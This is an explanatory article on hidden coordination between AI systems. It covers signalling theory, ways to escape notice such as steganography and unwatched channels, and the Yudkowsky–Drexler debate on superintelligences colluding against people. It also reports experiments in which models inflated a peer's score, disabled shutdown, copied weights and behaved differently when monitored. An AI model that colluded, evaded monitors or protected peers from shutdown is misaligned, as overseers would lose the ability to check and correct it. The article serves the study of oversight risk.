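# Could AI systems coordinate with each other through signals that people cannot observe?

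## What is the scenario, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

Hidden coordination between AI systems is a hypothetical failure of human control. Two or more capable systems carry out a joint plan that the people responsible for them did not intend, and they arrange it through signals those people do not notice. A signal is anything one system does that changes what another can infer or do, such as writing a sentence or editing a shared file. Systems coordinate when they choose their actions to fit together, whether or not they exchange messages. The stakes are higher when the systems also help build their successors, because a plan that reaches those successors can outlast the systems that began it.

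### The systems involved

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It computes its predictions using a very large set of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on examples or tasks. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little each time to make better outputs more likely. When the training consists of tasks, developers score each attempt, and this score is called the reward. Developers don't program the resulting behaviour line by line, so they know what they rewarded but have to test the model to find out what it learned. As it runs, the model also computes another large set of numbers, its internal state, most of which never appears in its text.

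An agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the boundary between agents and other AI systems is vague, and they use the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems. They call the person or organisation an agent acts for its principal. The overseer is everyone and everything that watches the agents and can step in, including people, monitoring software and other AI models.

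Self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the design, training data or code of more capable successors. Some of this is already ordinary practice, though people still direct the work. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude generated more than 80% of the code the company merged.

### The scenario step by step

Suppose a developer has a capable agent working on the training code for its next model. Other agents, some of them copies of the first, clean the training data, run the tests and review one another's changes.

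The agent first finds its peers, which is easy because the developer linked the agents so that they could divide up the work. Over many tasks, the agents come to share signals beyond the ones the developer set up. Something one agent does in a certain situation reliably precedes a certain action, and the others respond to it consistently. These signals can develop without any agent proposing them. The agents then begin to use them to carry out a joint plan. The plan could be as minor as reviewers approving each other's faulty work because training rewarded finished tasks, or as serious as shaping the training data so that the next model keeps a disposition the developer meant to remove. Meanwhile, the overseers check the records, find ordinary messages about data and tests, and approve the new model. If that model responds to the same signals, the next round of development starts with the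 arrangement already in place.

More detailed stories of this kind, such as the well-known 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tend to give the systems long-range goals. The basic scenario doesn't require such goals, only that training rewards the systems for some joint action and that people don't notice it.

### Collusion, miscoordination and conflict

The failure in this scenario is called collusion. Hammond and colleagues list it with two other failures, and they distinguish the three by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

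Miscoordination happens when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate, even though everyone wants them to. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American custom of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian custom of pulling over to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

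Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. One example is GovSim, a test in which 15 language models had to share a fishing lake, a common pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

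Collusion is the reverse problem, cooperation that people did not want. Economists and lawyers mostly use the word for secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and the standard example is firms jointly keeping prices high. Hammond and colleagues give three reasons why collusion between AI systems may not fit this usage. It can be hard to attribute intent to a simple trading algorithm. Existing law may not cover what the systems do. And two systems may have complementary interests that are bad for everyone else, without ever having been rivals tempted to compete. To cover these cases, collusion can be defined as coordination between AI systems that serves them or their tasks in a way the people responsible did not intend.

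The usual distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, is also less clear for AI agents. It was developed for people and companies, and Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents may communicate in ways very different from humans.

Preventing miscoordination and conflict could make the third failure, collusion, easier. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but they think conflict and collusion could get worse as systems become more capable. Several of the remedies they list for miscoordination and conflict (better communication, shared conventions, better models of other agents, cooperative dispositions) are also things a group of colluding agents would need, so a developer who succeeds in making agents work well together has deliberately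 put part of the scenario in place.

Collusion also matters especially for safety work, because many methods for controlling AI systems use one system to check another. One model looks for flaws in a second, or reviews its output and reports problems to a person. These methods assume that the two models do not collude.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can produce the three failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures from training and the market, unstable feedback between systems that adapt to each other, difficulties with commitment and trust, the emergence of group abilities or goals that no member has alone, and security weaknesses. Selection pressures and emergence are the main factors in the scenario above, where no agent needed to intend to deceive anyone.

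### Five conditions

The scenario requires five things to hold together.

1. The systems are in contact. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, define a multi-agent system so as to include agents that interact only by changing a shared environment, and contact has to be at least that broad: cutting the message link between two agents does little if both can write to the same database. At the limit, a common past can stand in for a link. Two decisions can only be correlated if information has flowed from somewhere, but, as Hammond and colleagues note, it may have flowed from a common cause, so two copies of one model may act alike without ever meeting.

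2. They share a meaning. A signal does nothing unless the receiver responds to it in the way the plan requires, and this takes a convention, a link between signals and meanings that works because each side expects the other to follow it. The driving experiment shows such a link missing between two systems with the same goal and nearly the same origin. Pulling the other way, many current systems descend from a common base model, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that such relatives may find it easier to reason about one another.

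3. They have a reason to cooperate. Something in their training or instructions has to make the joint action pay better, for each of them, than acting alone or alerting a person. Agents that serve rival principals may have no such reason. GovSim suggests that a reason may not be enough either, since the models there often failed to cooperate when all of them stood to gain.

4. The overseers do not observe it, or not until the plan has had its effect. A plan that people notice in time is an ordinary fault, and they can correct it.

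5. The effect matters. Two agents that settle into a private shorthand for "task finished" may meet every other condition and harm nobody. How much an unnoticed plan can do depends on what the agents may change without a person's approval, how many of them there are, and whether people can undo the result. Work on a successor's training scores badly on all of these counts.

Any one of these five conditions can fail on its own, and the scenario then fails. But several of them tend to become true together, because a more capable model is likely to be better at finding a shared meaning and at escaping notice, and people will trust it with weightier tasks. This makes the scenario more likely than it would be if the conditions were independent, in which case an even chance of each would give a one in 32 chance (about 3%) of all five. Any working team of agents also already has contact and much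 of the shared meaning. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the remaining three conditions: the agents' reasons to coordinate, how much overseers can see, and the limits on what the agents can do.

A developer also cannot determine whether agents could coordinate this way by testing each one alone, because contact, shared meaning, and what overseers can see all depend on the whole system. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in such systems non-compositional, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe whole. Their argument concerns what is possible and leaves open how often the five conditions occur together. They describe their approach as anticipatory, aimed at threats that have not yet been widely seen in practice.

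### Three ways to escape notice

The lack of observation needs closer attention, because people use "secret communication" for three quite different situations.

An unreadable signal is one that people can see but cannot interpret. For example, when two parents switch to a language their child does not speak, the child knows they are discussing something but not what they are saying. AI systems would be doing something similar if they exchanged symbols that they could use but a human reader could not understand.

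An undetectable signal is one that people cannot tell apart from ordinary behaviour. For example, a couple at a party might have agreed that a remark about the babysitter means "let's go home". The host hears the remark and understands the words, but doesn't know that it is a signal. Hiding a message inside an innocent one is called steganography. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that coordination between agents can be undetectable even when an overseer sees every message in full. If they are right, overseers cannot rely on reading messages alone to detect it.

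AI agents could also coordinate through an unwatched channel, whose messages people could read but do not. The agents need no skill at hiding messages there, because they can write in plain English. A large team of agents can write far more in a day than its overseers could read, so a channel may go unwatched even if nobody decided to ignore it.

The remedy depends on the kind of signal. If a signal is unreadable, an overseer can require plain language, or at least treat gibberish as a warning. If the channel is unwatched, a person or program needs to read it. Neither step helps with an undetectable signal, because the overseer has already read the message and found it innocent. The overseer must instead examine the agents' behavior or internal states. The evidence also differs by kind of signal. If we discover that agents exchanged plain messages on a channel nobody was reading, we learn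 a lot about the overseers but almost nothing about whether AI systems can hide a message from someone who looks.

A fourth term, covert channel, can overlap with any of these three. It refers to a route for information that the system's designers did not intend. The information itself may be fully readable to anyone who knows where to look.

### Where the idea comes from

The parts of the scenario are older than language models and come from different fields. The idea of machines designing their successors comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better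 ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage and adds that many people have since questioned it. Good's argument is about the growth of ability and doesn't depend on machines colluding with their successors.

A year later the British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, in which an American defence computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a line to it. Both governments agree. The machines start with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories too fast for anyone to monitor. When the two leaders cut the line, the computers fire nuclear missiles until it is restored. In the 1970 film, the exchange ends in a language that no human can interpret. *Colossus*, a page in Polster and Ross's collection of mathematical scenes in films, transcribes the scene where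 the exchange begins. Colossus opens with the multiplication table and reaches calculus in under an hour, and its designer tells the President that the machines are "establishing a common basis for communication". They start with no shared language and build one from truths that any calculating machine would recognise. Strictly, their signal is unreadable rather than hidden, because the engineers know about the line and have printouts of the traffic but cannot keep up with it.

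The computer scientist Butler Lampson studied a version of this problem from the overseer's side. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) asks how to run a program so that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller". A user might want this when giving private data to someone else's software. It is difficult because a program affects its surroundings in many ways besides its official output. Lampson gave six examples and sorted the leaks into three kinds: storage that another program can later read, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which were not meant to carry information at all. (Security engineers later broadened "covert channels" to include the storage leaks.) His remedy was to list every channel and block each one, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. The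 same doubt applies to attempts to isolate AI agents from each other.

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described the prisoners' problem, in which two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages on condition that he may read every one, and he will stop the exchange if he sees anything suspicious, so they can't use openly scrambled text. They need messages that look harmless to a careful reader but still carry the plan. Simmons showed that some digital signature systems, which people use to prove who wrote a message, could carry hidden messages of this kind, and he called the hidden route a subliminal channel. The overseer of a team of AI agents is in roughly the warden's position but has one advantage, because AI systems that nobody supplied with a code would have to find one some other way, whereas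 human accomplices can agree on one before their arrest.

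## Why might AI systems cooperate with each other rather than with people?

The two prisoners in Simmons's problem side with each other against the warden because they both want to escape. AI systems have no such obvious shared goal. They may come from different training runs and serve rival companies, and people can reward them for informing on each other. The debate over whether AI systems would side with each other anyway has mostly been about superintelligences, hypothetical systems far more capable than any person. In 2026, several groups also began testing whether current models favour one another.

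### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, the natural outcome would be for the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

The argument is that AI systems could have reason to cooperate even if they don't like one another or want the same things. Conflict is wasteful, and if people can switch the systems off, all of them have something to lose. Almost any group of systems can therefore find a joint plan that each of them prefers to staying under human control, but each needs confidence that the others will keep to it. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could get this confidence by prediction. It would consider the range of minds the other system might have, and cooperate if the other was likely enough to cooperate in return.

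People can't join such an arrangement, because they can't predict a superintelligence in this way. A system gains from being trustworthy only if its partners can tell that it is, and people would treat an honest system and a skilled deceiver alike. Yudkowsky adds that if people could predict a system that well, they would not need to play several against each other, because they could bargain with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

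Yudkowsky argues that an AI used to check another AI could cooperate with it instead. Suppose one system designs microscopic machines and a second inspects the designs for traps. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the inspector secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer can commit itself to giving half of everything to any inspector that approves its designs. If the inspector can verify that commitment, it gains more by approving the designs than by reporting them, and people see only that two systems with different goals agree. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences could not verify such a commitment, so the argument doesn't apply to every system that developers might use as a checker.

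### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued against the claim that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. If that claim is wrong, people could put the same questions to several systems they don't trust and use each to check the others. To refute the claim, Drexler only has to describe one arrangement in which collusion fails, and he does so by listing conditions that help or hinder it.

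| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | few systems have to take part | many have to take part |
| Defectors | the plan survives some refusals | a single refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | the systems share histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Communication | any two systems can exchange information | information flows through a few limited channels |
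| Repetition | they decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | each decides once and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | all of them know the circumstances, and know that the others do | they lack this common knowledge |

Drexler added the row on communication in later versions, including *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose conditions that make collusion harder. Several systems proposing rival answers will produce better ones, and a variety of critics will catch more mistakes. A fixed model that starts each problem afresh has no memory of earlier rounds, and developers tend to give each system only the information its task requires. Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligences infer one another's existence from very little evidence. He replies that they would also infer that some of the others are judges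 and competitors unlike themselves, and would conclude that collusion was too risky.

The development team described earlier, in which copies of one model work together over many tasks, is closer to the left-hand column. In the 2022 discussion, Drexler accepted that for some purposes people must treat several copies as a single source of information. Twenty reviewers running on the same model may therefore provide far fewer than 20 independent checks.

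### The 2022 exchange

Drexler republished the argument in 2022. Yudkowsky replied that it was presumptuous to think people could arrange circumstances in which 20 much smarter entities would choose an outcome they all liked less than cooperating with each other.

Drexler didn't accept this as an argument against his proposal. He asked for explicit assumptions, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had in 2015, because belief in inevitable collusion was leading people to dismiss a whole family of safety methods. He said that dismissing them would require something like a theorem. Yudkowsky answered that there would be no formal proof, and granted that in some possible set of 20 superintelligences one would betray the rest. He was much less sure that developers could find such a set with current training methods, which produce systems whose workings nobody can read.

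Both points are sound within limits. One workable arrangement is enough to disprove a claim of inevitability, but a developer who wants to rely on a particular group of reviewers needs evidence about that group.

They also disagreed about what kind of thing a superintelligence is. Drexler objected to treating intelligence as a property of minds with purposes of their own. He argued that a system could perform tasks at a superhuman level without lasting goals, and pointed to language models, which developers at that time trained mainly to predict text. Developers have since turned those models into agents that pursue a task for hours or days, which weakens this reply. It still has some force, because an agent can work hard at a task for a day without having goals that extend beyond that day.

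Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but he doubted that people could do enough with them before somebody built stronger ones, perhaps six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, to build defences that would limit what any later system could do. Yudkowsky preferred a single system confined to one engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. He objected that systems that spy on each other have to be good at thinking about deception. This is a real drawback of Drexler's plan, since a critic that knows nothing about deception is unlikely to catch any.

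### Are the systems' interests opposed?

Another participant asked why developers couldn't give the systems conflicting goals, so that each would gain by exposing the others. Yudkowsky replied that the goals would have to be almost exact opposites, because otherwise the systems could still gain something by cooperating. He added that nobody knows how to train goals that precisely.

A further participant thought the opposition was already there. If two systems each want to remake the universe to their own design, whatever one gets, the other loses. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game: the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so two players can't both gain. A reply that Yudkowsky endorsed listed the outcomes:

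- System 1 takes the universe: the payoffs are 1 and 0, which add up to 1.
- System 2 takes the universe: the payoffs are 0 and 1, which add up to 1.
- People switch both systems off: the payoffs are 0 and 0, which add up to 0.

The systems' total payoff can change, so the game is not constant-sum. Both systems would rather toss a coin for the universe, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5, than be switched off.

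The defender of the constant-sum view replied that people are contenders too, and that they win in the third outcome. Counting their payoff makes the payoffs in every outcome add up to 1 again. System 1 might then have as much reason to join people against System 2 as to join System 2 against people.

This move makes the game constant-sum again, but it doesn't rule out collusion, because any two of the three players can still gain at the expense of the third. It only removes one reason to expect that the two allies will both be machines. To support that expectation, Yudkowsky needs his claim that AI systems can judge each other's intentions while people can't judge the systems' intentions. The same participant thought this ability could also help people. If developers had even partly succeeded in giving some systems human-friendly goals, those systems could recognise each other and form a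 coalition that favoured people.

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on AI systems having goals beyond their immediate task, predicting each other much better than people can predict them, and expecting to gain more from a plot than from anything people offer. Drexler's conclusion depends on developers keeping the systems different from each other and limiting what they know. It also assumes that one dissenting system is enough to stop a plot, which requires that system to report the plot and people to believe it.

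### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the systems decide independently. Suppose 20 systems are considering a plot. If it succeeds, each has a 5% chance of ending up with everything, and if it fails, they all get nothing. People offer each system a guaranteed 2% of everything for staying loyal. If a system values a share in proportion to its size, plotting is worth 5% of everything multiplied by the probability of success. That exceeds the guaranteed 2% only if the probability of success is above 40%.

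Suppose also that the plot succeeds only if every system stays silent. If each system independently informs with probability 5%, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The plot is then worth about 0.018 to each system, slightly less than the offer, so each does better by taking the offer. If the systems are near-copies that all decide alike, the chance that all stay silent is 95%, and the plot is worth 0.0475 to each, more than twice the offer.

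The result for independent systems depends heavily on the assumptions. If each system informs with probability 4% instead of 5%, the chance of silence rises to 44% and the plot becomes worthwhile. The plot is also worthwhile if the 20 systems belong to four families whose members decide alike, because four independent decisions leave an 81% chance of silence. With a 5% chance of informing, the chance of silence falls below 40% only if there are at least 18 independent decisions.

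The offer also requires people to give up 40% of everything, in twenty shares of 0.02, which is why the threshold is 40%. If people halved the offer, a plot with a one in five chance of success would break even, and the independent systems would have reason to plot as well.

The choice also depends on how the systems value additional gains. Suppose each additional gain matters less to a system, so that it values a share at the share's square root. The guaranteed 0.02 is then worth about 0.14, while a 5% chance of everything is worth at most 0.05, so even near-copies would take the offer. But the plotters could agree to divide the winnings equally instead of gambling for them. Each system's twentieth would be worth about 0.22 if the plot succeeded. Joining the plot would then be better than taking the offer if the chance of success were above 63%, which it is for near-copies but not for independent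 systems.

People could also try to make AI systems more likely to inform on each other, for example by shutting down every plotter except the one that reports the plot. A system that doubts the others then has a reason to report first. This works less well on near-copies, since each has little reason to fear that another will decide differently.

### Would rival superintelligences restrain each other?

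The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what happens to people if several superintelligences compete. He assumes that each is too strong for any government to punish and gives no weight to human welfare, but wants something people produce, such as zinc. Each controls its own area and can either take everything at once or skim, leaving people enough to make staying worthwhile. If it takes everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's area.

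Call the gain from taking everything S, the gain from skimming in each period T, and the smaller gain in each period after people have left s. The model also needs a measure of patience, d, which is the present value of one unit of gain received a period later and lies between 0 and 1. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − d), and taking everything is worth S + ds/(1 − d). Skimming is at least as good when

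d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The system skims if the discounted loss from driving people away is at least as large as the extra gain from taking everything now. For example, if S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, it skims when d is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

The protection is limited because people lose something in every period even when the model works as intended, and they are safe from worse only while the superintelligence wants what they make and a rival would take less. Thompson also notes that people lose the option of leaving if the superintelligences collude. He argues that a patient superintelligence would still tax people rather than take everything, since people who lose everything stop producing, but he expects them to be worse off than under competition. The model assumes rivalry, so it can't show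 whether superintelligences would remain rivals. Patience may make collusion more likely, because it also helps rival firms keep a cartel together.

Two scenarios describe bargains between such rivals. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty for their governments and jointly design a successor that secretly serves the two systems. A 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also describes AI systems bargaining with one another. The writers chose how the bargaining would turn out, so these stories illustrate Yudkowsky's argument but are not evidence for it.

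### Do current models protect other models?

Drexler's plan needs critics that will report a fault in another system. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would do this when the report would get the other system shut down. The researchers told each of eight models about its past dealings with another AI agent, but did not ask it to protect that agent.

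In the replication *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), the record of past dealings gave the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In some scenarios, the model had to grade the agent's work, which the researchers had designed to fail, and a failing grade meant the agent would be shut down. In others, the model managed files, including the agent's weights, on a server that was about to close.

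All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its score, disabled the shutdown mechanism, moved its weights to another server, or followed instructions only when they believed someone was monitoring them. Rates reached 99% in some conditions. Models protected cooperative agents most, but also protected agents they recognised as uncooperative.

Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". In Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the researchers say they use "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behaviour and make no claim about consciousness or genuine intent.

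The replication tested the solidarity explanation by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, while keeping the history the same. Across four models, the rates for AI agents and for people did not differ significantly, so loyalty to other machines looks like a poor explanation. The models may instead be reluctant to harm any colleague they have a record of working with, which is still a problem if their job is to report that colleague.

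The replication, which tested five models, also confirmed that models generally protect another agent more when their past relationship with it was better, but its sample was too small to determine the size of the effect. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning made Gemini more protective and GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. When Kimi K2.5 did protect another agent, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification.

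In all these tests, one model acted alone, and the agent it protected did nothing in return. The tests show a bias that could make collusion easier, but they do not show two systems carrying out a joint plan. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions to help one another during a real break-in.

### Do models side with their own group?

Drexler also hopes that one honest critic can break up a false consensus. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people hear a group agree on a wrong answer. They gave 12 open-weight models questions along with answers from seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer, and counted how often a model switched from its own answer to the group's. The models switched 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when they were labelled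 as AI assistants like the model itself, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The difference between the human and unlabelled cases was not significant.

Adding one participant who gave the right answer helped less than Drexler would hope, and sometimes made models more likely to follow a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from another, models followed the majority 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. These figures are averages over three ways of grouping participants: AI or human, model family, and arbitrary colour. A critic from another company could therefore make a false consensus among similar models more persuasive. However, the models in these tests answered without reasoning first. When Soffer and colleagues had them reason, they followed a wrong majority with no group label only 6.7% of the time, and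 most of the group effects disappeared.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), Chen asks where such favouritism comes from. Chen put agents running on 18 models into small societies, usually of eight agents, and gave the groups arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of another. Chen then tested how each agent would divide ten points in one more decision.

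When the agent lost nothing by giving points away, the group name alone produced strong favouritism, with a median gap of about six points among the models that showed a clear effect. The gap fell to about two points when the agent could keep points for itself. Watching the group's behaviour had a larger effect than the name. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, this shared history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, and most models extended the favouritism to strangers with the same group name.

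Chen then replaced the real history with invented histories. Favouritism nearly vanished when the invented history showed the agents' group treating everyone equally, and it reversed when the history showed their group favouring the other side. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe. None of the groups was human, so the experiment doesn't show that models prefer machines to people. But it suggests that a team of agents could develop a habit of favouring its own members during ordinary work, even if no member had a long-term goal. The habit could also be corrected, since a different history produced different behaviour.

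Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided the points almost evenly after the real rounds. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, but it responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history in which two groups each favoured their own members.

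## How can two systems come to share a signal that nobody gave them?

AI agents on a team start with a shared language because their models all learned English from human text. To coordinate covertly, they also need signals with meanings that ordinary English doesn't supply. They can't easily discuss those meanings openly, because an overseer could read the discussion. The origin of human language poses a similar puzzle, because the first speakers can't have used language to agree on what their words meant.

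### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one act that fits it, and both players gain if the receiver picks that act. Lewis used the story of Paul Revere, in which a sexton in Boston hangs one lantern in his church tower if British troops are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well if both men had used it.

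Suppose there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The sender has four possible rules. Two give each state its own signal, and two send the same signal in both states. The receiver also has four possible rules, which makes 16 combinations. Two of these always succeed, two always fail, and the other 12 succeed half the time. Lewis called the two that always succeed "signalling systems". Nothing in the game favours one over the other. The number of equally good codes also grows quickly. With as many signals and acts as states, there are 6 codes for three states, 24 for four and more than three million for ten. So an outsider who knows exactly how the game works still can't tell which code the players use without watching them play.

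Once both players follow a code, neither gains by abandoning it alone, so it can persist even if it began by accident. Lewis's players follow it because each expects the other to, which requires them to reason about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later asked whether players who can't reason at all could arrive at a code.

### Learning a code with urns

The sender has two urns, one for each state. Each urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, which stand for the two signals. The receiver also has two urns, one for each signal, and each holds one ball for act A and one for act B. In every round, the state is randomly either A or B. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the matching signal. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the matching act. If the act fits the state, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same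 kind to the same urn. Otherwise, they only put the balls back.

At the start every draw is an even chance, so the players succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is A, the sender draws red and the receiver draws act A. The sender's urn for state A now holds two red balls and one blue, and the receiver's urn for red holds two balls for act A and one for act B. Their chances in the next round are:

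- In state A: (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61%.
- In state B: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, or about 42%.
- Overall: the average of the two, 37/72, or about 51%.

State B is now harder because the receiver tends to read red as A, while the sender still sends red half the time in state B. But this also helps the players reach a consistent code. If the next state is B, they have a 1/4 chance of succeeding with blue and only a 1/6 chance of succeeding with red, so a success is more likely to reinforce blue. A success with blue raises their overall chance of success to 5/9, or about 56%, while a success with red returns it to 1/2.

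*Learning to Signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proves that these players reach a signalling system with probability 1 in the long run, even though they have no plan and don't know that another player exists. The two codes are equally likely by symmetry.

In larger games, the sender and receiver can get stuck with an imperfect code. Suppose there are three states, and the sender has learned to send red in both A and B, and either blue or green in C. The receiver answers red with act A or act B at random, and answers blue or green with act C. They always succeed in state C and succeed half the time in the others, so two-thirds of the time overall. They could use green for state B instead, but if only the sender made that change, the receiver would still respond with act C. In *Reinforcement Learning in Signaling Game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved that urn learners can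 settle permanently into partial codes like this one. In simulations by the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett (2006), about a tenth of runs with three states and more than half of runs with eight failed to reach a perfect code.

A shared signal is also harder to develop when some states are more common than others. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that ignores the signals and always chooses the act for that state succeeds 90% of the time, so it has little to gain from learning to use them.

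Training an AI system, like the urn game, makes whatever preceded a reward more likely. Developers who train several agents together and score them on the team's result supply the repeated situations and shared reward that the urn players need. Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, so any further learning has to happen through the agent's record of earlier exchanges.

### Signals that stand out

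Players who begin with similar expectations can skip much of this learning. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to try to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 of 42 chose heads. Two people picked at random from that group would match about 75% of the time, although the game gives no reason to prefer heads.

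A choice that stands out in this way is a focal point. People can coordinate on it because each expects the other to notice it too, and that expectation depends on a common background. Most of Schelling's respondents, for example, lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there to New York arrive at Grand Central.

Developers train language models on overlapping collections of human writing, so two models from different companies may pick the same option out of several as the obvious one. Copies of one model make even more similar choices. This shared background is like starting the urn game with extra balls of the same colours already in the urns.

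Overseers also have a chance of guessing focal points that come from human culture, such as "heads" or "noon". Focal points that come from quirks of a model's training would be harder for people to guess, but easier for another copy of the model.

### Agents that learned to communicate from scratch

From about 2016, researchers played games like Lewis's with neural networks in place of urns. This field is called emergent language research, and Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, define it by its use of agents with no previous training. The early work aimed to teach agents to interact and had little to do with secrecy. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that an agent can't learn to interact just by passively absorbing data, so researchers gave agents tasks that required them to communicate.

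One of the first tasks was another prisoners' puzzle. Each day a guard takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light that the prisoner can switch on or off. The light is the prisoners' only means of communication. Any prisoner may declare that everyone has now visited the room, and they all go free if the declaration is right but die if it is wrong. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained teams of three and four agents on the puzzle, and the agents learned to use the light without being told what it should mean. The most effective training method passed corrections from the receiving agent back to the sending agent, so the sender learned directly how to adjust its signals.

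*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2017) describes a game between two agents. The sender saw two pictures, knew which one was the target, and sent a single symbol. The receiver then had to pick the target. The agents learned to succeed almost every time, but their symbols didn't match human categories well until the researchers also trained the sender to label pictures with English words.

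Agents' success at a task doesn't imply that people can understand the code they develop. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), one agent asked questions about an object and another answered. They reached near-perfect accuracy in every setting, but when they had enough symbols, the answering agent ignored the questions and gave each object its own symbol. This made a poor language, because knowing the symbol for a blue square doesn't help anyone recognise the symbol for a blue circle. The agents moved towards a compositional language, which builds messages from reusable parts such as "blue" and "square", only as the researchers restricted them further. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), however, agents that had to coordinate their movements in a grid world developed compositional protocols, and new agents could learn them from others.

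Codes can also be easy to interpret if researchers design the system that way. *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, describes Belgian experiments in which agents invented words for 37 datasets, including measurements of wine and NASA's data on planets around other stars. The agents started without a vocabulary and revised their words after successes and failures. Each word corresponded to a typical example that people could trace back to the sensor readings to find out what the agents were talking about.

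### The Facebook negotiation bots

The best-known case of machines supposedly inventing a secret language is a 2017 Facebook project in which two agents bargained over books, hats and balls. The agents had learned from human negotiations and then practised against each other. The researchers rewarded them for good deals but not for keeping to English, and their English became garbled. One agent wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating the last two words.

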